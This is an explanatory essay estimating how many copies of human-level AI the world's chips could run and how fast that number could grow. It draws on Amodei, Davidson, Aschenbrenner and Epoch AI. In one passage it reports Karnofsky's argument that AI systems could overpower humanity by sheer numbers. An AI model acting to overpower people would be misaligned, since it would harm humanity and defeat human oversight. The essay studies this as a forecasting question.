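# How many human-level AI agents could run at once, and what a fast transition would mean

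## What is being forecast?

A developer that has trained an AI system can run many copies of it at once, limited by how much computing hardware it can pay for. Several forecasters argue that soon after AI systems match skilled people at mental work, the computers that exist by then could run millions of copies, many of them working faster than a person thinks. Human-level AI would then arrive as a large workforce, and its size and speed would matter as well as the ability of each copy.

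The best-known version of the forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines "powerful AI" mostly by what the system can do, but also by its scale. He wrote that the computers used to train the model could afterwards run millions of instances of it, and that the model could take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Each copy could work on its own task, or the copies could collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups given extra training in a speciality. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

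The essay gives one date for the hardware and another for the AI itself. Amodei wrote that the millions of instances matched the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. He thought 2026 was the earliest likely year for the AI, but added that it could take much longer. He did not show how he arrived at the number of instances, and he worded it loosely, writing "millions of instances" in one line and "these million copies" in the next.

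Amodei explained the speed figure in a footnote, writing that AI systems of 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. A rough check supports his figure. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes to read a 500-word page, about 60 times as long as the AI, and a typist at 50 words a minute needs ten minutes to produce one, about 30 times as long. Amodei also observed that larger models tend to run more slowly and better chips more quickly, and that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out. But his comparison covers only reading and writing pages. How much sooner a system finishes a piece of work also depends on how much it writes along the way, how often it has to start again and how long it waits for other things to happen.

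In January 2026, Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and gave a larger number. He asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, have appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. The 50 million is part of a thought experiment ("Imagine, say"), and he did not present it as an estimate. The essay's speeds are inconsistent. The definition gives 10 to 100 times human speed, while the thought experiment has AI systems operating "hundreds of times faster than humans" and, later in the same sentence, a country that takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Perhaps the larger figure is raw speed and the smaller one allows for delays in the slower outside world, though he did not say so.

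Because these differences multiply, Amodei's words allow readings that differ 500-fold in total work. One million instances at 10 times human speed would do as much work as 10 million people, about the population of Portugal. Fifty million at 100 times human speed would do as much as 5 billion people, which is more than are now employed worldwide.

### His dates and his confidence

In the February 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he thought the "country of geniuses" was one year away and not ten. Amodei put the chance of it arriving within ten years at 90%. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. He attributed the other half to the possibility that models never fully master work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to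 Mars or writing a novel, because they learn fastest where someone can check the answer, as in programming. Later in the interview, he raised the ten-year figure to between 95% and 99%.

He is much less confident in his short-range forecast. He said he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that the date was one to two years away, or maybe one to three, which means between early 2027 and early 2029. He also said that his hunch in 2024 had been "2026, maybe 2027", which is firmer than what he wrote at the time, and that an error of a year or two would not surprise him. Amodei disagreed with a view Patel mentioned, that AI is already "basically at AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for human-level AI) and only slow adoption hides it. He said that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in the room and in Washington would know.

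Amodei has kept to roughly this timetable since. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power on them, hold "for only a year or two longer". In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he called for companies to slow down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described AI as passing human abilities "in domain after domain".

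Between October 2024 and June 2026, the early end of his forecast moved from 2026 to about the middle of 2027. That is a modest slip for a prediction of this kind, and he became more confident over the same period. He bases the forecast on a decade of fairly smooth improvement, which anyone can examine, and on what he sees inside his own company, where AI writes much of the code. This second basis is harder to weigh, because he sees new models months before the public does, but he also runs a business whose value rises with belief in the forecast, and outsiders cannot check his impressions. No published model produces the 50/50 figure, which is best read as the judgement of a well-placed observer with a stake in the forecast.

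Knowing when the technology will arrive does not settle when its effects will follow. Amodei told Patel that the trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after the "country of geniuses", and conceivably five. This uncertainty is one reason Anthropic has bought less computing power than his timetable might seem to call for.

### What it means to run a copy

A language model, the kind of system Amodei has in mind, is essentially a very long list of numbers. *Training* sets these numbers. Computers feed the model enormous amounts of text and adjust the numbers until it predicts that text well, then adjust them further based on its scores on practice tasks. Engineers measure text in *tokens*, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, and training takes trillions of them. Running the finished model is called *inference*. The computer calculates the next token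 from the text so far, adds it to the text and repeats.

An *instance*, or copy, is one running session of a trained model. Two people asking the same chatbot questions at once are using two instances of one stored model. An *agent* is an instance that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and that takes many steps without a prompt for each. Amodei's forecast is about agents. His definition includes tasks that last hours, days or weeks, which the system carries out as a good employee would, occasionally asking for clarification.

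The unit of computing is the *FLOP*, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication, and FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works. Data centres hold many kinds of chips, so analysts often convert their capacity into *H100-equivalents*. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and it can perform about a thousand trillion operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. A site with 100,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, has a capacity of 200,000 H100-equivalents.

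With these terms, we can explain Amodei's remark about the computers used for training. To finish training within months, a developer needs a vast number of chips. When training ends, those chips are free for other work, and one instance needs only a small share of them. So a company that can train such a model already has enough chips to run many instances of it at once.

AI differs most from human labour in that a trained model can be copied without being trained again. A hospital that wants a second surgeon has to wait for another person to go through medical school, while a developer only has to train a model once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, attributes this difference to computers' ability to copy both programs and memory exactly. A new instance can therefore start with everything an earlier one had in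 memory as well as with its skills. An operator can save an instance, pause it, and resume it later on another machine. It can also train one specialist, start as many copies as customers want, and halt them when demand falls without losing anything. The supply of chips and electricity then limits the number of instances, and a developer can add those far faster than a country can educate people.

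### Ability, number and speed

A phrase such as "millions of geniuses at 100 times human speed" combines three quantities: how capable each instance is, how many run, and how fast each works. A change in one is not equivalent to a change in another.

A fleet of 1 million AI instances, each working at 10 times human speed, amounts to 10 million *human-equivalent workers* (number multiplied by speed). So does a fleet of 10 million equally able instances working at human speed. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that matches a person's working day on tasks the AI can do. If the work consists of 10 million separate one-day jobs, both fleets finish it in a day.

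Extra instances don't speed up a project of 100 steps if each step is a day's work for a person and depends on the result of the one before. No instance can begin step 40 without the result of step 39. The time needed is the number of steps divided by the speed of a single instance.

| Fleet | Separate one-day jobs finished per day | Time for a chain of 100 one-day steps | Same chain, with a one-day wait after each step |
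|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million instances at 10 times human speed | 10 million | 10 days | 110 days |
| 10 million instances at human speed | 10 million | 100 days | 200 days |

The last column adds a delay that no instance can shorten, such as a day spent waiting for cells to grow in a dish. The faster fleet then finishes the work less than twice as fast, even though each instance still thinks ten times as fast. Amodei himself notes that cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace. Because many experiments must be done in sequence, he says, a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

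He is more hopeful about projects that do not depend on one another. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things. He thinks many and perhaps most of these discoveries are independent, so researchers could pursue a large number at once, and many more talented researchers could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. If so, the number of agents matters a great deal in biology even where their speed does not. The tenfold figure is his own estimate, based on his experience in the field and on past discoveries that scientists could have made years earlier.

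Ability sets a different kind of limit. If no instance in either fleet can do step 40, doubling a fleet's size or speed won't get the project past that step. Genewein and colleagues note that running more instances of the same system would not make any one of them more intelligent, though they think a large organisation of instances might achieve more than any member could alone. They treat this question of organisation separately from the question of scale.

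### Which human?

A count of human-level agents also depends on which human they are compared with, and the two most important documents here use very different standards.

Amodei sets a high bar for what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove theorems that nobody has proved and write extremely good novels. It can work in every way that a person at a computer can, with more skill than the most capable people in the world. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. He avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and too associated with science fiction.

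Genewein and colleagues do use the term AGI, for a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be well above human level on many tasks, since current models are already superhuman in many respects and fall short mainly in generality. Their next category, artificial superintelligence (ASI), is far more capable. As an example, they describe a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They say a system at expert level in every area would fall between the two categories, but they don't name it. One instance of Amodei's powerful AI would belong in that gap or a little above it.

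A system can reach median human ability years before it matches a Nobel laureate, so "a million human-level agents" might refer to different years and very different capabilities, depending on the standard. The median across all adults is also an awkward standard for work, because the median adult cannot read an X-ray or audit a bank. A million agents of median ability at those tasks would replace no radiologists or auditors. To estimate how many *jobs* the agents could do, a forecaster needs to compare them with the people who hold those jobs.

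An average also hides unevenness. Genewein and colleagues warn that AI systems may be far above human level at one task and below it at another. Amodei accepts that AI's strengths differ from a person's, but thinks models are improving fairly evenly in all areas, so the unevenness may not matter in the end. If he is wrong, the tasks at which agents remain weak will limit how much of a job they can take over, however many of them run.

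Patel proposed a more everyday test. He employs video editors, who learn his taste and his audience's over months. He asked when he would have no preference between an editor who had worked with him for six months and an AI that had done the same. He had found that models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" at tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript, but he still hired people because he could not help a model improve at the job over time as an employee does. Amodei replied that a model can already hold about a million tokens in context, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that this and the breadth of its training might together be enough. He was not certain, and added that Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job.

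He gave his hunch of one to three years in answer to this question about the editor. He expects the country of geniuses to be able to do the editor's job, so he expects both at the same time. Someone who doubts that a model can learn a job by reading about it could accept all his figures for hardware and speed and still expect far fewer useful workers.

The two documents also differ over what to count. Amodei treats each instance as a person and the whole as a country, so a datacentre running 50 million instances would hold 50 million geniuses. Genewein and colleagues could count the same datacentre as one superintelligence, because they say a single ASI may consist of millions of instances that act on the world in parallel.

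## How is the number of AI workers calculated?

To calculate a figure such as Amodei's "millions of instances", forecasters usually estimate how many tokens a stock of chips can generate in a day, then divide by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day. They can estimate the supply of tokens from the number of chips and the size of the model, though rarely to within a factor of ten. The number of tokens in a day's work is a judgement about what AI text is worth, and forecasters' estimates of it differ by more than a hundredfold.

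### Counting from the training cluster

The simplest estimate of supply requires only two facts about a model: how much text it trained on and how long the training took.

Let P be the number of *parameters*, the numbers that training sets. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a value calculated from the text so far and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so generating a token takes about 2P operations. Training costs three times as much per token, because after the same forward pass the computer works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4P more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6PD operations. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and P then counts only those.)

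If training lasted T seconds, the cluster carried out 6PD/T operations a second. When the developer switches it to generating text, at 2P operations a token, its output is

(6PD/T) ÷ 2P = 3D/T tokens a second.

Model size, P, cancels out because a larger model needs more compute to run but also took a larger cluster to train in the same time.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The same cluster can then generate three times as many tokens, 45 trillion, in the same time, or about 5.2 million a second. If a person thinks at ten tokens a second, that is enough for about 520,000 copies working at human speed.

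Amodei forecasts millions of instances working at 10 to 100 times human speed. On the same assumption about human speed, each would generate at least 100 tokens a second. Even at that minimum, a million of them would need 100 million tokens a second, about 19 times what this cluster can supply. The size of a 2024-style training run therefore doesn't imply "millions of instances" at those speeds. His forecast could still be right, because developers' clusters are growing and the training cluster is only part of what a large developer uses.

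### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at generating text as they are at training, but in practice they are much less efficient at generating it. During training, a chip processes long stretches of text at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During generation, it produces each session's tokens one at a time and must fetch the model's parameters from memory at every step, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Operators compensate by running many sessions together, so that they share each fetch. But each session also needs memory for its own text, so fewer sessions can run together when they are long.

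Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumed in an October 2025 estimate that chips run at 5% to 30% of their peak speed when generating text. A well-run training job might reach 40%. At 10% instead of 40%, the 520,000 copies would fall to 130,000.

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a copy that generates ten tokens a second may still finish a job more slowly than a person who thinks at that rate. The same number of copies then does the work of fewer people.

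Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training on scored practice tasks, lowers the estimate instead, because 6PD does not include the computing used for the model's attempts at those tasks. Suppose a developer spends 100 days training on 15 trillion tokens of text and another 100 days on reinforcement learning, using the same cluster. Someone who knew only the amount of text and the total of 200 days would calculate 260,000 copies, half the correct number.

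### The estimates of 2022 to 2024

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published an early estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. It argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. His figures came from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with biology. He assumed a system that arrives in about 2036, takes 10³⁰ operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing used to train it could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴), or about 300 million years, which is the same as running 300 million copies for a year each.

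The year is only a convenient unit. If training had taken 100 days, the same cluster could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. Karnofsky said his estimate of several hundred million copies was equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He regarded that as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

In April 2023 Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, based a calculation on an existing model, GPT-4. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, he took an outside estimate that OpenAI had used 3×10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 and assumed that training had taken four months, which means the cluster ran at 3×10¹⁸ operations a second. He worked out the model's size from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that a training budget is best used with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A model of that size would need about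 10¹² operations per token, so the cluster could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to work on 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each.

Davidson pointed out that these would be 300,000 instances, not 300,000 separately stored models, which would have needed far more memory than OpenAI had. He chose ten tokens a second because he defined expert-level AI as one that does as much with each token as a human expert does with a tenth of a second of thought. He explicitly excluded systems that match experts only by thinking for much longer. Reasoning models have since made much of their progress by thinking for longer.

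Davidson expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation, to millions for GPT-5 and tens of millions for GPT-6. He assumed that each new model would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text of the last. In the formula, the parameter count P cancels and the amount of training text D rises tenfold, so the number of copies also rises tenfold. He reasoned that if GPT-6 were as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, the company could go from hundreds of researchers to tens of millions.

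Karnofsky's hypothetical system takes ten times as much computing to run as one of Davidson's copies of GPT-4, but about 33,000 times as much to train, so Karnofsky ends up with about 3,000 times as many copy-years. Their results don't conflict, because they were describing very different machines.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his estimate on the prices of chips and tokens. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he assumed that by 2027 a leading developer would have the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100, at a cost of about $1 an hour each. OpenAI was then charging $0.03 for a thousand tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, or about 33,000 tokens for a dollar. At that rate, each chip would generate about 33,000 tokens an hour, and 30 million chips would generate about a trillion. He estimated human thought at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an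 hour, so a trillion tokens an hour would match the output of roughly 200 million people working day and night. He reserved half of the chips for experiments, which left the equivalent of 100 million people.

Aschenbrenner's result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that frontier models would cost about as much per token in 2027 as in 2024, despite being far more capable. He pointed out that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release. The second is his figure for the speed of human thought, which is a sixth of Davidson's ten tokens a second. Using Davidson's figure would reduce Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers to about 14 million. Aschenbrenner called his calculation a rough order-of-magnitude estimate, and said the exact numbers mattered less than showing that the scale was plausible.

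Aschenbrenner also showed how an operator could run fewer copies at higher speed. He relied on the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's estimate that an operator can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies. In Aschenbrenner's example, a fleet running at about five times human speed becomes roughly 1 million copies at about 100 times human speed. When k is 5, the fleet loses four-fifths of its output, because the computing power that ran 125 copies now does the work of 25.

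### Carrying the number forward

Davidson assumed that running a model would take more compute as models grew, and Aschenbrenner assumed that it would not. The difference is modest over one generation of models, but it compounds. An example starts with Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 and assumes a training run 10,000 times larger, at 3×10²⁹ operations, completed in the same four months. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chip production could support a run of between 10²⁹ and 5×10³⁰ operations by 2030, a range that includes this example.

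If the compute needed per token rises in proportion to training compute, the larger cluster can still run only 300,000 copies, but there is little reason to expect this because developers have increased training text along with model size. If they follow the Chinchilla rule, compute per token rises with the square root of training compute, which is a hundredfold increase in this case, and the cluster can run 30 million copies. If compute per token stays the same, it can run 3 billion.

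Another approach assumes that an AI worker needs as much computing power as a human brain. A common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of one H100. The larger cluster would then run the equivalent of 30 million brains, or 300 million at Karnofsky's lower estimate of 10¹⁴.

A forecaster can also start from the number of chips and their measured output. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts the output of a server with eight H200 chips (H100s with more memory) at about 1,500 tokens a second in ordinary commercial use, or nearly 190 per chip. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 100 million H100-equivalents will be available for training in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. At 190 tokens a second each, 100 million chips could run 1.9 billion copies at Davidson's rate, or 19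 million if the model takes 100 times as much compute to run as those of early 2026.

So far the evidence favours Aschenbrenner on how much compute each token takes. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, Epoch AI estimated 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. Davidson's extrapolation implied 10 trillion, about 17 times the top of that range. The estimate for GPT-5 is also lower than Davidson's figure for GPT-4. But models now generate many more tokens for each task, so an AI worker may still need a lot of compute.

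In all these examples, a token from a model counts as equal to a token of human thought. A forecaster who doubts this has to adjust the number of workers. If a model needs ten tokens to achieve what a person achieves with one, its ability per token is 0.1, and the number of copies should be multiplied by 0.1 to give the number of human-equivalent workers. Dividing by 0.1 is an easy mistake, and it would make a weaker model look like a larger workforce. If the model needs 1,000 tokens for each human token, 30 million copies are equivalent to 30,000 workers.

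### One cluster or the world's chips?

Estimates based on the training cluster assume that the developer runs its AI only on the computers that trained it. This might sometimes be true, because a government worried about theft could forbid anyone to run the model outside its own sites, and rival developers would be reluctant to give up their chips.

A company whose AI can do any remote job can turn rented computing directly into revenue, so it can outbid almost everyone else for cloud capacity and use the profits to rent more, until it has most of what is for sale. If two companies have such an AI, they bid against each other, and the chips end up running human-level AI whichever company wins. If someone steals the model and publishes it, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. In each case, the number of AI workers depends on the world's supply of computing, and the size of the training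 cluster matters only for the first few months.

The market already works somewhat like this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. SpaceX, which has its own AI developer, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. So some companies do sell computing to their competitors, at least at today's stakes.

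Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates the number of AI workers worldwide, using work by METR, a research organisation that gives AI agents and people the same software tasks and records how long the people take. Milkweed calculated that $80 spent on models did about as much as 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 per hour. Milkweed assumed that the hourly price of an H100 chip was twice that, so one chip could do the work of two people on tasks that models can already complete. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's installed stock was about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If all of them were used only for this work, they would match 8 million people, under 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

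The estimate depends heavily on the hourly price of a chip. Milkweed's figures imply about $12. At $3, $6 buys two hours of chip time instead of half an hour, and the estimate falls from 8 million workers to 2 million.

The 01.me post estimates a similar total for early 2026, 6.8 million "digital employees". It assumes that there are 6 million H200-equivalents worldwide, that 60% of them are running models, and that each digital employee uses 100 tokens a second. A cross-check based on AI companies' revenue gives about 8 million, and one based on electricity supply gives about 15 million. The agreement is less reassuring because the assumed stock of chips is almost certainly too small. Epoch AI's median estimates for just five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025.

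Milkweed and 01.me also count workers on shift at the same moment. People work about 40 hours of a 168-hour week, while chips can run for all of it. If customers had enough work to keep the chips busy through nights and weekends, Milkweed's 8 million AI workers would do as much in a week as 34 million people.

### Epoch AI's 7 million

In October 2025, Epoch AI made a more careful estimate of how many human-equivalent workers a single company, OpenAI, could deploy on the tasks its models can perform.

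Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used around 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. These would carry out about 10²⁵ useful operations a day at 5–30% of peak speed. GPT-5 needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could generate roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Usage offers a check on that range. OpenAI reported 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolated from that count's growth to estimate that ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion a day. Assuming 4,000 tokens per message, and adding 25% for developers who use the model through their own programs, the total is about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 19 trillion. Google's models were reportedly processing over 30 trillion a day at about that time, which suggests that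 the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

Epoch AI then used two very different methods to estimate the number of tokens in a human working day. In one, it assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The alternative was to measure how many tokens GPT-5 actually uses to do a person's work. On METR's tasks, it typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output is equivalent to the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

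Combining the two gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is a fair central estimate, but the top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom, so even the median's first digit is too uncertain to rely on.

These are human-equivalent workers, because the calculation divides a full day of output by what a person does in eight hours. The number of instances differs from the number of workers. About 2.2 million instances, each generating 100 tokens a second around the clock, would produce 19 trillion tokens a day.

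The choice of working day makes a large difference, so the table compares the published figures. We calculated the last column by dividing Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens by each figure.

| Basis for the figure | Tokens in an eight-hour day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought at 100 tokens a minute (Aschenbrenner) | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Human thought at 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
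| Human thought at 10 tokens a second (Davidson) | 288,000 | 66 million |
| An agent generating 100 tokens a second (01.me) | 2.9 million | 6.6 million |
| GPT-5's use of tokens on METR's tasks (Epoch AI) | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |

The figures based on human thought are the weakest. They measure work by inner speech, although people do a great deal of thinking without words and plenty of inner speech produces nothing. They also depend on the assumption that a model's token is worth as much as a person's. The METR figures have neither problem because they are based on the number of tokens a model used to finish a job that a person had also done, but they cover only software work. Epoch AI notes that in translation, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. This is one reason Epoch AI did not rely on METR's tasks alone.

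Even a measured figure depends on which tokens a forecaster counts. Milkweed quotes results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that agents worked on in eight-hour runs. On average, an agent wrote about 499,000 tokens per run and read about 29 million, mostly because it had to reread its own earlier work at each step. Rereading takes much less computation than writing because the computer can store and reuse most of the earlier calculation. But a forecaster who divides all the tokens a company's AIs read and write by only the tokens one worker writes will get far too many workers.

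### Why the brain gives a smaller number

Older forecasts often ignored tokens and divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. For comparison, Epoch AI tried dividing OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day by a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that must be a slip, since its estimate of 7 million is 70 times this figure.

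Part of the remaining gap comes from the length of the working day. The comparison counts 24 hours of brain activity per worker, while the token method counts a person's output over eight hours. If each worker needs only eight hours of brain computing a day, OpenAI's chips could support about 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20.

The rest comes from how little computing a language model needs for each token. A commenter in the forum discussion *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* pointed out that 10¹⁵ operations a second would run a leading language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. The brain method therefore gives each AI worker enough computing to write hundreds of times as fast as a person thinks, so it yields fewer workers.

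It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth. If the brain's extra computing does something useful that language models lack, such as learning on the job, then future systems that can do a whole job may need more computing per worker than GPT-5, and the low figure could be the better guide. If most of that computing is used for seeing, moving and staying alive, the brain is a poor guide to how much computing office work needs. Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate of 10¹⁵ is itself very uncertain.

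### The same sums with 2026 figures

Epoch AI has since published better figures for chips. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million, and that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing that year to run models. That implies about 870,000 chips for running models, 1.8 times the number in the October estimate. If everything else stays the same, OpenAI could generate 34 trillion tokens a day and deploy about 13 million human-equivalent workers. If the five developers that Epoch AI tracks all divided their chips the same way, together they could deploy about 45 million.

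These updates only redo the arithmetic and are probably less reliable than the original estimate. They assume that each chip still supports about 15 workers, as it did with GPT-5. OpenAI has since released larger and more capable models, and models with longer reasoning will support fewer workers per chip, though those workers may be able to do a wider range of tasks. The chip count also dates from last December.

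Google published a more recent total at its developer conference in May, when its models were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 103 trillion a day (Spider's Web, *Google pokazał swoją potęgę*, 2026). At 240,000 tokens per working day, this would be equivalent to 430 million workers. It would be 13 million to 129 million at the rates of token use on METR's tasks, and 3.5 million if we count everything that the RE-Bench agents read as well as wrote. The highest of these estimates is more than 100 times the lowest, though all use the same total.

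None of them is a sensible estimate of Google's AI workforce. Its search engine writes AI summaries for more than 2.5 billion users a month, and nobody would have hired a person to write them. Tokens processed through Google's interface for software developers are closer to paid work. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts these at nearly 32 billion a minute in late October, or about 46 trillion a day. But that count still includes tokens used by every chatbot and customer-service tool that other companies have built on Google's models.

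Token counts can be badly misleading. *Sam Altman, dezvăluire din interiorul OpenAI* (HotNews.ro, 2026), citing Axios, reports Altman's remark that OpenAI's heaviest user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month. A person thinking at Epoch AI's rate would use about 5 million over 21 working days, so this one user's tokens would count as 20,000 workers. Six years earlier, the heaviest user consumed about 100,000 tokens a month. Consumption has risen a millionfold, but it is safe to assume that the heaviest user's output has not. Some companies now rank employees by token use, which encourages them to use more tokens whether or not the work requires it.

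### Which assumption matters most

The estimated number of AI workers several model generations ahead depends mainly on whether models need more compute to run as they grow. For current systems, the estimate depends mainly on how many tokens count as a day's work. Analysts have made the most progress on chip data, but better chip data can narrow the range only a little. The table shows how much the number of workers changes when one assumption varies across its range and the rest stay fixed.

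| Assumption | Range | Change in the number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the cost of a token when training grows 10,000-fold | None, to fully in proportion | 10,000-fold |
| Tokens in a working day | 48,000 to 8 million | About 170-fold |
| Basis for one worker's computing | Eight hours of a brain, or Epoch AI's token estimate | About 20-fold |
| Chips available | OpenAI's for running models (870,000), or all those of five developers (6.1 million) | 7-fold |
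| Chip speed when generating text | 5% to 30% of peak | 6-fold |
| Operations per token for GPT-5 | 100 billion to 600 billion | 6-fold |
| Hours that the chips work | 8 or 24 a day | 3-fold |

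## How fast could that number grow?

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million AI workers covers one company in October 2025. Projecting the total a few years ahead requires a growth rate, and published rates range from about 2x to 25x a year. The range is so wide because the lowest rate covers only chips, while the higher ones add gains from better software and better models. Those gains are real but harder to convert into a number of workers.

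### The rates that forecasters multiply

The lowest rate comes from AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean (2025) estimated the scenario's chip supply in *Compute Forecast*. He expected that each year a square millimetre of chip would deliver 1.35 times as much computing and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Together, these would multiply the world's stock of AI computing by about 2.25 a year.

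Genewein and colleagues also count improvements in software. They estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on computing hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same performance to a third. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. This is the yearly growth in *effective compute*, which is physical computing multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so a data centre whose software becomes three times as efficient counts as three data centres.

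Most of the evidence for the factor of 3 comes from training models, but the number of AI workers depends on how much computing it takes to run them. Work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) suggests that the cost of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, has fallen at about the same rate.

At tenfold growth a year, 1,000 instances become 100 million in five years. In ten years the number grows 10-billion-fold, so each instance running today could become more instances than there are people. Genewein and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment about what follows if the trends of the past decade hold for another. Spending, at least, can't keep growing at its current rate for that long. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimated that the world's capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.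 If it kept growing 2.5 times a year, in five years it would be about as large as today's entire world output.

They also estimate that if spending stops growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold each year. A constant budget could then run four times as many copies each year, and about a million times as many after ten years. Both calculations are for copies of an AI whose ability stays the same. They acknowledge that more advanced models may need far more computing. Developers may also use much of the extra capacity for research, which leaves less for running workers.

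In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate a much higher rate, about 25-fold a year. They say that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010 and that better algorithms contribute another factor of 3, so effective training compute grows more than 10-fold a year. The computing available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying this by 10 gives 25, or growth of 2,400% a year. They put the growth of human research effort at under 5% a year, and so they claim that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's.

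This product probably does not measure labour. The computing available for inference determines how many copies can run, while training mainly determines how capable each copy is. Multiplying the two makes sense only if a model with ten times the effective training compute does ten times as much work per copy. Nobody has established such an exchange rate, and it would surely vary from task to task. A better-trained model may translate a routine contract no faster than its predecessor, in which case the extra training adds almost no labour. The same model may find a software fault that no number of copies of its predecessor could find, and no multiplier is large enough to represent that gain.

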